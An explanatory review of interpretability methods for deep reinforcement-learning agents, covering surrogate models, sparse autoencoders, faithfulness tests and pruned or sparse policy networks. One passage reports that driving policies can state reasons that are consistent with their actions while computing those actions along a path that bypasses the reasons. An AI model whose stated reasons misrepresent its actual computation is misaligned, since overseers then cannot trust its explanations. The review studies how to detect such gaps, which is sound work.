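# Sparsity and layer-wise interpretable surrogates for deep reinforcement-learning networks: what they recover and what they miss

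## What a surrogate for a policy network is, and how it can be tested

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that bring it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Each decision depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers, and people cannot read the reasons for it from them. Researchers have tried making the network sparse, which means forcing most of its weights or activations to zero so that fewer parts remain to inspect. They also fit a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the network, and inspect the surrogate instead. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining these agents and listed 34 that fit a surrogate to a policy, 17 of them with decision trees.

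A surrogate can give the same answers as a network but compute them differently, which is the main reason this work is hard to judge.

### Policies, values and layers

At each time step the agent is in some state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Often it receives only part of the state, called the observation, such as the current frame of a game. An episode is one run from the start to the goal or the time limit, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Many training algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. When γ is below 1, near rewards count for more than distant ones.

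An agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. It either assigns one action to each state or assigns a probability to each action. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards, and the action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The more Q differs between actions, the more return the agent can lose by choosing the wrong one. A policy network computes the action or the action probabilities from the observation, and a value network estimates the expected return. Some agents have only a network for Q and take the action with the highest value, while others learn a policy and a value function together.

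A network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neurons' outputs, called activations, change with every observation, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A convolutional layer applies the same small block of weights at every position of an image or grid, so its output is a stack of grids called channels, each with one value per position. A recurrent network carries some of its activations over to the next time step as a memory. A transformer computes one vector of activations per position in each layer. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that in a vision-language-action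 policy, which controls a robot from camera images and an instruction in words, a position is a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action.

### Three places for a surrogate

Cut a policy network at some layer. Let F stand for everything up to and including that layer and g for everything after it. With observation x and action a,

a = g(F(x)), and z = F(x)

is the vector of hidden activations at the cut. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, divide image classifiers in this way, and the same division works for policies.

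A surrogate can map x to a, replacing the whole network. This is the oldest approach, and researchers were already training decision trees on the predictions of neural networks in the 1990s. Such a surrogate relates only inputs to outputs and does not include z.

A surrogate can also map z to a, replacing g and keeping F. Hada and colleagues do this with an oblique tree, in which each node tests a weighted sum of activations instead of the usual single feature, and most of the weights are zero. The tree shows which hidden features lead to which output, but it doesn't explain the features themselves. To understand a rule such as "if activation 41 exceeds 0.3, go left", a reader still has to know what activation 41 represents.

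A surrogate can also map z to a new version of z, written as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary, leaving F and g unchanged. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for an agent that plays a rule-guessing game. The dictionary entries are candidates for the quantities the layer represents, but they don't show how g combines those quantities into an action. Surrogates that take z as input are layer-wise surrogates, whether they output an action or a new version of z.

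### What is sparse, and how to make it so

"Sparse" means that most entries are zero, and it can describe a network's weights, its activations or a surrogate's terms. If the weights are sparse, most connections between units are permanently absent. If the activations are sparse, few units are active on any one observation, though every unit may be active on some observations. If a surrogate's terms are sparse, each tree node or linear rule uses few features. None of these kinds of sparsity implies the others. For example, a 100-by-100 identity matrix has 99 percent of its weights at zero, but if every entry of its input is active, every entry of its output is too.

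The direct way to ask for sparsity is to penalise the number of non-zero entries. For a vector w this number is the L0 norm, ‖w‖₀, and training minimises

error + λ‖w‖₀,

where λ sets the price of each entry. The trouble is the search. With p candidate features there are 2ᵖ subsets to choose from, more than a billion at p = 30, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, class the resulting problems as NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves all of them efficiently. The usual stand-in is the L1 norm, ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values. It is convex, which makes it far easier to minimise, and it also drives entries to exactly zero. But λ now sets the number of surviving entries only indirectly.

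The L1 penalty has a second drawback, which *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes as shrinkage. The penalty pulls every active coefficient towards zero, including those that ought to be large. For example, suppose the right value of a coefficient is 1 and the model minimises (1 − f)² + λ|f| with λ = 0.4. Setting the derivative to zero gives f = 1 − λ/2 = 0.8. An L0 penalty with the same λ would add the same 0.4 for every non-zero f, so the best choice would be f = 1.

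The top-k rule avoids both problems by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero, so at most k entries are nonzero. However, an entry that never reaches the top k receives no training signal and stays dead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on language models in which up to 90 percent of entries in large dictionaries died this way. In that work, an extra training term for dead entries and a better starting point reduced the share to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million entries.

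### Why one neuron responds to several things, and what a sparse autoencoder does about it

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated quantities, and Shi and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is superposition, in which a layer represents more quantities than it has neurons. A layer of m neurons has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so if more than m quantities each get a direction, some directions must overlap. The second is that the directions may not line up with the neuron axes, which can happen even when the layer has enough neurons. For example, if two quantities have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both quantities, although a rotation would separate them without loss. A neuron that responds to several quantities therefore doesn't prove that the layer uses superposition.

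A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for the directions without anyone naming the quantities first. It has an encoder, which turns the activations z into a longer code c, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation ẑ:

c = ReLU(Ez + b₁)
ẑ = Dc + b₂
loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖c‖₁

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are learned biases. Each entry of c is a latent, and the matching column of D is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction. Training usually keeps the columns of D at length 1, because otherwise doubling a column and halving its latent would lower the L1 penalty without changing ẑ. Variants replace the L1 penalty with the top-k rule or a learned threshold for each latent.

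A small case shows the arithmetic. Shi and colleagues describe three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that two neurons hold three quantities:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose the three quantities are "key nearby", "enemy nearby" and "door open". The first neuron's activation rises with the first and falls with the other two, so it responds to three unrelated things. Now suppose only "enemy nearby" is present, with strength 2. The activations are z = 2d₂ = (−1, 1.73). Take an SAE with zero biases that uses the three directions as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns. The encoder computes (−1, 2, −1), and the ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, which gives the code (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2d₂, which is exactly z. With λ = 0.1, the reconstruction term of the loss is 0 and the penalty term is 0.2.

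The scheme depends on the quantities rarely occurring together. If key and enemy are both present with strength 1, then z = (0.5, 0.87) and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right latents active but at half strength, giving a squared error of 0.25. If all three are present with strength 1, the directions cancel and z is (0, 0), so no method could distinguish this state from one in which all three are absent.

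*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that, without further assumptions, no amount of training for reconstruction can reliably separate quantities that always occur together. Such quantities are common in agents, because an environment built from a few rules contains many things that occur together.

### Predicting behaviour and describing the computation

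In an invented example, an agent walks through corridors, and at each step it either goes straight on or turns. A lamp burns at every bend and nowhere else. The network's action depends on whether a wall blocks the way, and if one does, the agent turns. Someone fits a decision tree to 1,000 states that the agent visited, 200 of them at bends. The tree has a single node, which tests whether a lamp is lit.

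| Corridor | Lamp | Network | Tree | Visited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bend | lit | turn | turn | 200 |
| straight | dark | go on | go on | 800 |
| bend | dark | turn | go on | 0 |
| straight | lit | go on | turn | 0 |

The tree and the network agree in all 1,000 states, so the tree perfectly predicts what the agent will do in these corridors. However, it is an incorrect explanation of why the agent does it, and moving the lamp is enough to make the tree and the network disagree.

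The claim that a surrogate predicts a network's behaviour is separate from the claim that it describes the computation producing that behaviour. *Learning from learning machines* (2021), an essay on surrogates in science, likewise distinguishes matching a response from matching the mechanism behind it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use the terms behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness. They study driving policies that state reasons in words before acting, and show that consistency between observation, reasons and action is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness, because a policy can produce perfectly consistent reasons while computing the action along a path that bypasses them.

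The lamp example is not unusual. Vidal and Ferry cite what the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect": many models with different features and structures often predict the same data almost equally well. If many surrogates fit, we cannot use a good fit to identify the one that matches the network's internal workings.

Some researchers explicitly make only the weaker claim. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) ran trained agents for 200 episodes, described the states using features that people can understand, and estimated which features influence other features and the action. In a strategy game, for example, their graph has an arrow from the number of barracks to the number of light units. They tested their models only on states where the graph gave the action at least one cause. On those states, the models predicted the agent's action with 86.0 to 91.4 percent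 accuracy across four environments. An ordinary decision tree did better in the simplest environment, balancing a pole on a cart (94.1 against 91.4 percent), and worse in the other three. Zhang and colleagues state that the causal models are meant to match the policy's behaviour over the collected trajectories, not to recover the agent's internal reasoning or its neural computations. "Causal" in their title therefore refers to relations among things in the game, and their tests would not support a causal claim about the network's units or layers.

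Looking inside the network does not by itself settle the stronger claim. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a named quantity from a layer's activations. In the corridors, a probe for the lamp would succeed in every visited state even if the network discarded all information about the lamp in its first layer, because the wall signal predicts the lamp. Shi and colleagues add that linear probes can read many properties of the inputs even from networks with random weights. A weak probe score also does not show that a quantity is absent. In a case they work through, one neuron holds the difference f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are independent and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either quantity, whereas a readout with a ReLU errs only when both equal 1 and explains about 95 percent of the variance at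 p = 0.05.

### Five tests

**Fidelity on visited states.** Fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate picks the same action as the network. Researchers usually measure it on states the agent reached while the network was controlling it. Measuring it takes little compute, and a low value is enough to show that the surrogate is not a faithful copy. A high value has to be compared with a baseline, because if the agent runs right in 90 percent of states, a rule that always picks "right" has 90 percent fidelity.

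Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that every such score is an average over some distribution of inputs and supports a claim about that distribution only. He gives a bound on the sampling error: with n independent samples, the measured average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For the tree in the corridors, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 give a margin of 0.043, so the true fidelity is at least 95.7 percent. An exact binomial interval, which suits yes-or-no scores better, raises this to 99.6 percent. Successive states of one episode resemble each other, so in practice 1,000 states are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent samples would be. More visits would not settle the question about the lamp, because the two rows of the table that would decide it never come up.

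**Return when the surrogate acts.** The surrogate chooses the actions in place of the network, and the experimenter compares the returns. This test can reveal failures that a fidelity score hides. One wrong action may lead to a state the network's agent never reached, where the surrogate has had no training, and errors then accumulate. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy learned by imitation depends on the states its teacher visited and may not be robust to new ones. They also list fidelity and performance as separate measures, and either can be high when the other is low. Where several actions are equally good, a surrogate can earn the full return while often disagreeing with the network. High fidelity with poor performance has a parallel outside reinforcement learning. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*,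 fitted surrogates to regression networks and found several that matched the network closely but predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

A good return shows that the surrogate is a competent controller under the test conditions. In the corridors, the lamp tree gets exactly the same return as the network.

**Fidelity on changed states.** The experimenter alters the environment so that features that used to occur together no longer do, then compares the surrogate's actions with the network's again. This is the first test the lamp tree fails, because it disagrees with the network wherever the lamp has moved. Foutter and colleagues use the same idea on driving policies. If a policy changes lane and its stated reason is a fallen tree, they edit the tree out of the image and check whether the policy still changes lane.

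Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified model can closely match the original on familiar inputs but differ from it on new ones. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep, and then simplified one attention layer, which determines which earlier positions the model draws on. When they reduced the layer's vectors from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model still made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On patterns outside that set, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model deviated considerably. A different simplification, which forced all attention onto a single position, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. A simplified model can therefore understate or overstate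 how well a network will perform in new conditions. In a model trained to complete program code, simplifying one attention head left 75 percent of predictions unchanged for repeated words in the training language, and as few as 61 percent in languages absent from the training data.

Passing this test rules out only the rival explanations that the changes were designed to tell apart. It does not rule out an explanation that nobody considered, such as an effect of the lamp, because nobody would have moved the lamp to test it.

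**Splicing in.** To test a layer-wise surrogate, the experimenter substitutes it for the part of the network it imitates and lets the agent act. For an SAE, this means computing g(ẑ) instead of g(z); for a tree on hidden features, it means replacing g with the tree. If the return doesn't drop, the reconstruction has kept what the later layers need in the states the agent visited.

That is more informative than a small reconstruction error. Squared error weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, even if that variation barely affects the output. Shi and colleagues cite a language-model case in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents near one such direction, whereas an SAE trained partly on the model's final output had two. Removing the direction after the first word of the text hardly changed the model's predictions.

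Splicing in still does not show that the latents are the parts the network itself uses. According to the same survey, SAEs trained only to preserve the output learned different latents from one training run to the next and routed the computation differently. This can happen in the corridors. Suppose the layer has one direction for the wall and a perpendicular one for the lamp, both of length 1, and they are always active together in visited states. An SAE can represent the pair with two latents, for an L1 penalty of 2, or with one merged latent halfway between them, for a penalty of 1.41. Both reconstruct the pair perfectly, so training favours the merged latent, and splicing in does not reveal the merger. At a bend with the lamp removed, the merged latent returns half of the wall signal and an equal amount of false lamp signal.

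**Interventions with matched random controls.** In an intervention, the experimenter changes activations or weights by hand and checks whether the result matches the surrogate's prediction. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a driving policy that states its plan before acting. If the stated plan governs the action, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must make the car turn right, whatever the camera shows. In the corridors, the experimenter adds the wall direction to the activations on a straight stretch, and the agent turns. Adding the lamp direction at the same strength has no effect, which refutes the tree without changing the lamp itself.

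The controls matter because almost any large disturbance can change a network's action. A matched control applies a change of the same size to the same number of units in the same layer, but in a random direction. If pushing along a supposed "go left" direction makes the agent go left in 60 of 100 states, and random pushes of the same size do so in 55, only the five-point difference supports the label.

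Asiaee distinguishes two kinds of claim that such experiments can support. A component-effect claim is that some unit, channel or path contributes to a behaviour. An abstraction claim is the stronger claim that the simpler model matches the network when the experimenter makes corresponding changes to both, such as copying in some internal values from a run on another input. How well they match depends on how drastic the changes are, so a score obtained by swapping each value with probability 0.1 supports a different claim from one obtained at 0.5.

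Interventions also have limits. A hand-set activation may never arise in play, so the network's response to it may be an artefact. Removing a unit may have no effect because another unit carries the same signal. Even a real effect can be small. Shi and colleagues report that removing a neuron that detects French text raised the error measure by 8 percent in a small language model, but by 0.2 percent in one about a hundred times larger. Reports should therefore give the size of an effect as well as its direction. The most convincing result is a correct prediction about an intervention that was not used to fit the surrogate, because matching the network's outputs does not by itself ensure that a surrogate will predict such interventions correctly.

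## Pruned agents and the inputs they keep

Pruning removes weights from a network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs to run. It may also make a policy network easier to read, because an input that has lost all its connections cannot affect the action. Early work on pruned agents grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. They claimed that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes the hypothesis as well supported, but adds that nobody has found a practical way to identify the tickets before training, and cites Frankle's own view that people should no longer research them. The experiments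 on agents are still useful because they show which inputs an agent can do without.

### Train, prune, reset

Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for winning tickets with iterative magnitude pruning, which repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent for a set number of steps and keep the checkpoint with the highest average return.
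2. Remove the 20 percent of the remaining weights that are smallest in absolute value, ranking the weights of all layers together.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had before the first round, and start again.

After n rounds, a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the weights remains, which is 11 percent after ten rounds and about 1 percent after twenty. The result is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros for each layer that marks which connections remain.

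A ticket combines the surviving weights' starting values and positions with the share of weights that each layer keeps. Vischer and colleagues compared the ticket with three baselines, each discarding more of it than the last, to see which of these matters.

| Version | Starting weights | Positions | Share kept per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | original | original | original |
| Shuffled weights | shuffled within each layer | original | original |
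| Shuffled weights and mask | shuffled within each layer | shuffled within each layer | original |
| Random | drawn afresh | drawn at random | discarded |

If shuffling the pruned network's initial weights lowers the return, the initial values mattered. Any further loss from also shuffling the mask is due to which connections were kept, and the remaining gap to a randomly pruned network is due to the share of weights kept in each layer.

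These comparisons used two training algorithms: DQN, which learns action values, and PPO, which learns both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). The tasks ranged from balancing a pole to simulated walking robots and Atari games. In fully connected agents, shuffling the starting weights did little harm, but shuffling the mask as well made the return fall at much lower sparsity. In convolutional agents the starting weights mattered more, especially in the Atari games. Keeping the layer shares did not always help. In the simulated-robot tasks, where both the actor and the critic were pruned, the version that kept the shares did worse than the random one.

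Vischer and colleagues also trained agents by imitation. A student network learned to reproduce an expert's action probabilities on states from the expert's own play, so it never had to explore. These students tolerated more pruning before their return fell than agents trained by reinforcement did. They suggest that a weight that is small at the end of training may have been needed earlier, while the agent was still exploring. However, imitation also supplies steadier data and a more direct learning signal, and the experiments did not separate these effects from that of exploration. Both kinds of agent played the same task, so the difference in the number of weights they needed reflects how they learned it, and the size of a ticket is therefore not a measure of the task alone.

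### What the masks kept

Pruning often removed all of an input's connections to the first layer, so the agent could no longer use that input. This is clearest in a maze game on a 10-by-20 grid, where the agent collects coins and avoids poison and two patrolling enemies. The observation has six channels, mostly one for each type of object, for a total of 1,200 binary inputs. From the enemy channel, pruning removed only cells that the enemies could not reach. When Vischer and colleagues trained a new, dense network on only the remaining inputs, it learned the task as fast as one that received all 1,200.

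They found similar patterns in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on small grids with a binary channel for each type of object:

- In Freeway, where the agent crosses a road, the channel for the slowest car lost the most connections. Only the cells that the agent needs in order to react in time remained.
- In Space Invaders, the mask dropped enemy bullets more than one step away from the agent.
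- In Breakout, it dropped the bottom row of the channels for the ball and its trail, because the game is over once the ball gets there.

Control tasks have far fewer inputs, but agents can still do without some of them. A simulated walker trained to full performance with 11 of its 22 inputs, and a four-legged robot did so with 22 of 28. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, only the pole's angle and angular velocity remained after pruning. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, the mask kept the two angular velocities and dropped all the sines and cosines of the angles.

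These masks also depend on how the experimenter sets the starting weights. The popular Kaiming scheme gives smaller weights to layers with more inputs, usually with a standard deviation of √(2/n) for a layer with n inputs. This gives 0.04 for the maze's 1,200 inputs, 0.18 for a hidden layer with 64 inputs and 0.71 for the four inputs of Cart-Pole. Since the second pruning step ranks all weights together, initialisation alone makes the maze agent's input weights likely to be pruned and protects Cart-Pole's. Vischer and colleagues had to divide the starting weights of the input layer by ten before pruning reliably isolated the few necessary inputs in the control tasks within a few rounds. Shrinking them further made pruning remove input weights too aggressively. The weights in the input layer all start at the same scale, so the order in which inputs disappear is still informative, but the number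 that disappear by a given round partly reflects the initialisation.

### From the mask to the mechanism

A mask may not show which inputs the original agent used, because the agent retrains in every round, and retraining can move a computation from one input to another.

Take a new agent in the corridors from the lamp example, where a lamp burns at every bend. Suppose this agent turns when

0.6 · wall + 0.4 · lamp > 0.8,

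where each input is 1 if the thing is present and 0 if not. In the states it visits, the sum is either 1 or 0, and it behaves perfectly. Pruning removes the smaller weight, the lamp's. After the reset, training raises the wall's weight above 0.8, and the agent again behaves perfectly. The mask now suggests that the lamp never mattered. Yet at a bend with the lamp removed, the original agent computes 0.6 and walks into the wall, while the pruned agent turns. The mask correctly shows that the wall is enough to solve the task, but is wrong about how the original agent solved it.

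An input that a pruned agent ignores may still have influenced the dense agent, but some masks don't carry this risk. A cell that an enemy can never enter is always zero in the enemy channel, so it cannot have influenced the dense agent. The bottom row in Breakout is almost as safe, because no decision remains once the ball reaches it. The risk is real for inputs that vary and that an agent could use, such as distant bullets or the cart's position. Vischer and colleagues justify dropping the cart's position and velocity by noting that the laws of motion are the same in every inertial frame. But the standard Cart-Pole task also ends if the cart runs off its track, so a dense agent has a reason to use the position, even if a sparse agent can manage without it.

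Training new agents on the surviving inputs shows that those inputs are sufficient. To find out which inputs the dense agent from the first round used, an experimenter could hold the supposedly irrelevant ones constant, without retraining, and count how often the agent's action changes. This intervention takes far less compute than twenty rounds of training.

There may also be more than one working mask. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, fine-tuned language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, updating only a random 1 percent of the weights. Across three models and two types of task, this matched or beat updating all the weights. Different random selections worked, even though any two shared less than 0.5 percent of their combined weights, about what chance would give. The comparison with pruned agents is loose, because the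 other 99 percent of the weights kept their pretrained values rather than being removed. Still, the result shows that success with one small set of weights is poor evidence that the set is special.

Masks are even harder to interpret beyond the first layer. Vischer and colleagues leave open whether their interpretation of the input mask extends to later layers. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studied networks simple enough for their features to be read directly, and concluded that a ticket consists of a mask and its starting values. According to the same paper, the hidden features of ordinary deep networks are usually too opaque for researchers to tell what a mask preserves.

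### Penalties that remove weights during training

Pruning in rounds means training the agent many times. The alternative is to penalise non-zero weights while the agent learns. The L0 penalty, being a count, has no useful gradient. Goddla (2024), in *Optimal Policy Sparsification and Low Rank Decomposition for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted an existing solution that multiplies each weight by a random gate z. With u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,

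s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)
z = min(1, max(0, (b − a)s + a)), where a < 0 and b > 1.

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the gate switches. Stretching s to the interval from a to b and then clipping it makes z exactly zero with some probability. Training adjusts α for each weight. The penalty is the sum over all weights of the probability that the gate is open, σ(log α − β log(−a/b)). The penalty is smooth in α, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it.

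In Cart-Pole, Acrobot and a lunar-landing task, the policies Goddla selected had 24 to 53 percent of their weights set to zero and matched or slightly beat the dense policies in most comparisons. The largest gain was in Acrobot with PPO, where the sparse policy scored −91 and the dense one −127. In Super Mario Bros., a policy with 93 percent sparsity outscored the dense one, and the L0 penalty produced more zeros and higher rewards than L1 or L2 penalties. However, these figures make the method look better than it is. For each of the three simpler tasks and each algorithm, Goddla trained with ten penalty strengths and reported the policy with the best sum of reward and sparsity. The sparse policies also took longer to converge in all six of these comparisons. In the lunar-landing task with PPO, the sparse policy took 3,640 steps and the dense one 1,397. Goddla aimed to compress the networks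 and reduce overfitting, and did not examine what the remaining weights compute.

A mask derived from an L1 penalty is useful only when combined with trained weights. Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025), in *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents with one hidden layer on the MinAtar versions of Breakout and Space Invaders. They first trained a dense network with an L1 penalty and built a mask by dropping every hidden-layer weight below the average size, leaving about 9 percent of the connections. They then trained new agents with this mask and compared them with dense agents and with agents whose equally sparse masks came from other rules, using 30 runs of each.

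The L1 mask did significantly worse than a random mask in Breakout, and no better in Space Invaders, when the hidden weights were fixed at random values and only the output layer learned. When the hidden weights could also learn, the L1 mask beat the random mask in both games and did not differ significantly from the dense network. This is compatible with the shuffled-weights result of Vischer and colleagues, whose agents trained their weights after the shuffle. In these experiments, the positions of the connections helped when training could fit new weights to them, so a diagram of the surviving connections shows only part of the computation.

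Davelouis and colleagues also tried masks that connect each hidden unit only to a patch of neighbouring cells, which might be expected to suit a game played on a grid. With fixed weights, this mask was the best in Space Invaders but did badly in Breakout. With trained weights, it was the worst in both games. The ranking of masks changed with the game and with whether the weights were trained, which is another reason not to infer a task's structure from the mask that scores best.

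### When removing weights raises the return

Whether sparsity reduces return depends on the task and the size of the network. Vischer and colleagues found that agents in MinAtar's Freeway kept performing well at high sparsity, while those in Breakout and Space Invaders got steadily worse as pruning continued. In the continuous control tasks, the first rounds of pruning improved the return.

Deep reinforcement learning often performs worse as networks grow, and pruning helps most in networks that are too big to train well. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) removed weights at random once, before training, and never restored them. Small layers kept a larger share of their weights than large ones. They tested this on four difficult simulated-movement tasks. In a network of about 109 million parameters, more sparsity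 consistently helped, and returns rose by up to 40 percent over the dense version on tasks such as making a simulated humanoid walk. In the default network of about 4.5 million parameters, a little sparsity helped slightly, but a lot did clear harm because too few weights were left to represent a good policy. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later used the same technique, removing a random 60 percent of weights before training.

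Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to easier optimisation. During training, many neurons in the large dense network's critic became nearly inactive and its gradients shrank, so it gradually stopped learning. Reinitialising parts of the network partway through training restored learning. The sparse network did not decline this way or benefit from reinitialisation. Its critic's features varied along more independent directions, and updates from different training examples interfered with one another less.

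None of this makes the agent easier to interpret. The mask is random and was fixed before training, so it contains no information about what the agent attends to. At 90 percent sparsity the large network still has about 11 million weights, more than twice as many as the whole default network. Removing weights also made the activations less sparse, since fewer neurons became inactive and the features became more varied, which leaves more active parts to explain. A higher return shows that the network trained better, but it doesn't measure how interpretable the network is.

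### Few active units over frozen random features

All the methods so far impose sparsity on the weights. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports sparse activations that appear without any penalty or pruning. The agents play Atari games from the screen. Three convolutional layers with random weights turn the image into 3,136 features, and two fully connected layers of 64 units each follow. Training changes only these two layers and the policy and value outputs. Norton counts a unit as active if its average activation exceeds 0.01.

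Norton's main result is that in Pong without random disturbances, 1 to 3 of the 64 units in the first trained layer stay active when the convolutional layers are frozen, compared with 58 to 64 when those layers learn too. But in Norton's data for individual runs, the five undisturbed runs with frozen layers had 3, 4, 6, 8 and 8 active units, and all of them won comfortably. The runs with only one or two active units used "sticky actions", in which the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25, and they lost on average, with returns from −0.9 to −11.5 on a scale from −21 to 21. Three further runs that introduced sticky actions gradually ended with 5, 7 and 11 active units and returns of 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7. The data still show far fewer active units with frozen convolutional layers than with trained ones, but they do not support the claim that one or two units are enough for good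 play.

In other games the frozen agents used more units, 17 to 26 in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders, and Norton suggests that the number rises with how many variables the task requires. That suggestion rests on only four games and on rough estimates of the number of variables in each. When the layer was doubled to 128 units, one Pong run had 5 active units and another had 14, so the count isn't a fixed fraction of the layer, but it varies widely between runs of the same game.

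Norton tested the active units by ablation, which means setting chosen units to zero while the agent plays. In one Pong run with three active units, zeroing the other 61 lowered the return only from 15.2 to 14.8, while zeroing the three lowered it to −21, the lowest possible score. The first result is useful because a unit with a low average activation could still fire strongly at rare but decisive moments, and evidently none of the 61 did. The second is much less useful because zeroing the active units keeps almost all information about the screen from reaching the next layer, which would make any agent that relies on the screen fail. Agents with all 64 units active also dropped to −21, because for them the test zeroes the entire layer.

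The ablations also do not show that the small set of units becomes necessary before the agent learns to play. Norton bases this claim on three Pong runs in which ablation after only 5 million training steps gave the minimum return of −21. Two of those agents were already scoring −21 with nothing removed, so ablation could not have lowered their return. The test becomes informative from 15 million steps onwards, when all three agents scored above the minimum without ablation.

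A network with few active units can still be hard to describe. Each unit takes a weighted sum of 3,136 random features, so three units involve more than 9,400 weights, and the features have no intended meaning. In one expert agent with three active units, Norton measured how much each unit's activation differed between the actions up, down and stay. One unit's activation barely differed (a score of 0.014, against 0.72 and 0.80 for the others) but correlated with the agent's value estimate, so Norton labelled it a value encoder. Yet zeroing it cut the return from 19.4 to 7.4. The value output does not affect the choice of actions after training, so removing a unit that affected only the value output would not lower the return. The policy must therefore depend on this unit too, perhaps in combination with the other two, which a score for single units would not show.

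Frozen layers can also hurt performance. In Breakout with sticky actions, the three frozen agents trained under that condition scored 49 to 63, while an agent with trained convolutional layers scored 298. Two frozen agents trained without sticky actions fell from 351 and 303 to about 26 when Norton switched them on. The number of active units in these two agents changed by at most four, so the count is a poor indicator of whether an agent can still play.

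The ablation check was most useful in Freeway. Always pressing "up", without looking at the traffic, earns about 65 percent of the best possible return. In Norton's data, four of the six frozen Freeway runs kept their return after ablation removed their active units.

| Frozen run | Sticky actions | Active units, first layer | Return | Return without them | Return without active second-layer units |
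|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| 2 | no | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| 3 | yes | 2 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.4 |
| 5 | yes | 2 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| 6 | yes | 1 | 22.2 | 21.5 | 20.8 |

Run 4 had no active units, and its constant bias terms alone kept the agent moving up. Runs 1, 5 and 6 had no compact representation of the traffic, though a reader who saw only their unit counts would have looked for one.

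Norton counts runs 2 and 3 as genuine bottlenecks because removing the active units stopped the agent from scoring, but that conclusion is doubtful too. Both agents scored about the same as one that always presses "up", and well below the 33 to 34 that good agents reach. In run 2, removing the second layer's active units cut the policy off from nearly everything on the screen, yet the return rose slightly, to 22.4. A unit that is always on can constantly push the agent towards "up", so removing it would stop the agent even if the agent had never responded to a car.

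## Weight penalties that split a policy into modules

Pruning a network's smallest weights leaves the remaining connections scattered, and beyond the input layer it is hard to tell what they do. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, also make a policy network's weights sparse, but they penalize long connections more than short ones so that the remaining weights form separate groups, or modules. Explaining a large network neuron by neuron is impractical, so they hope people can understand a policy by learning what each module does.

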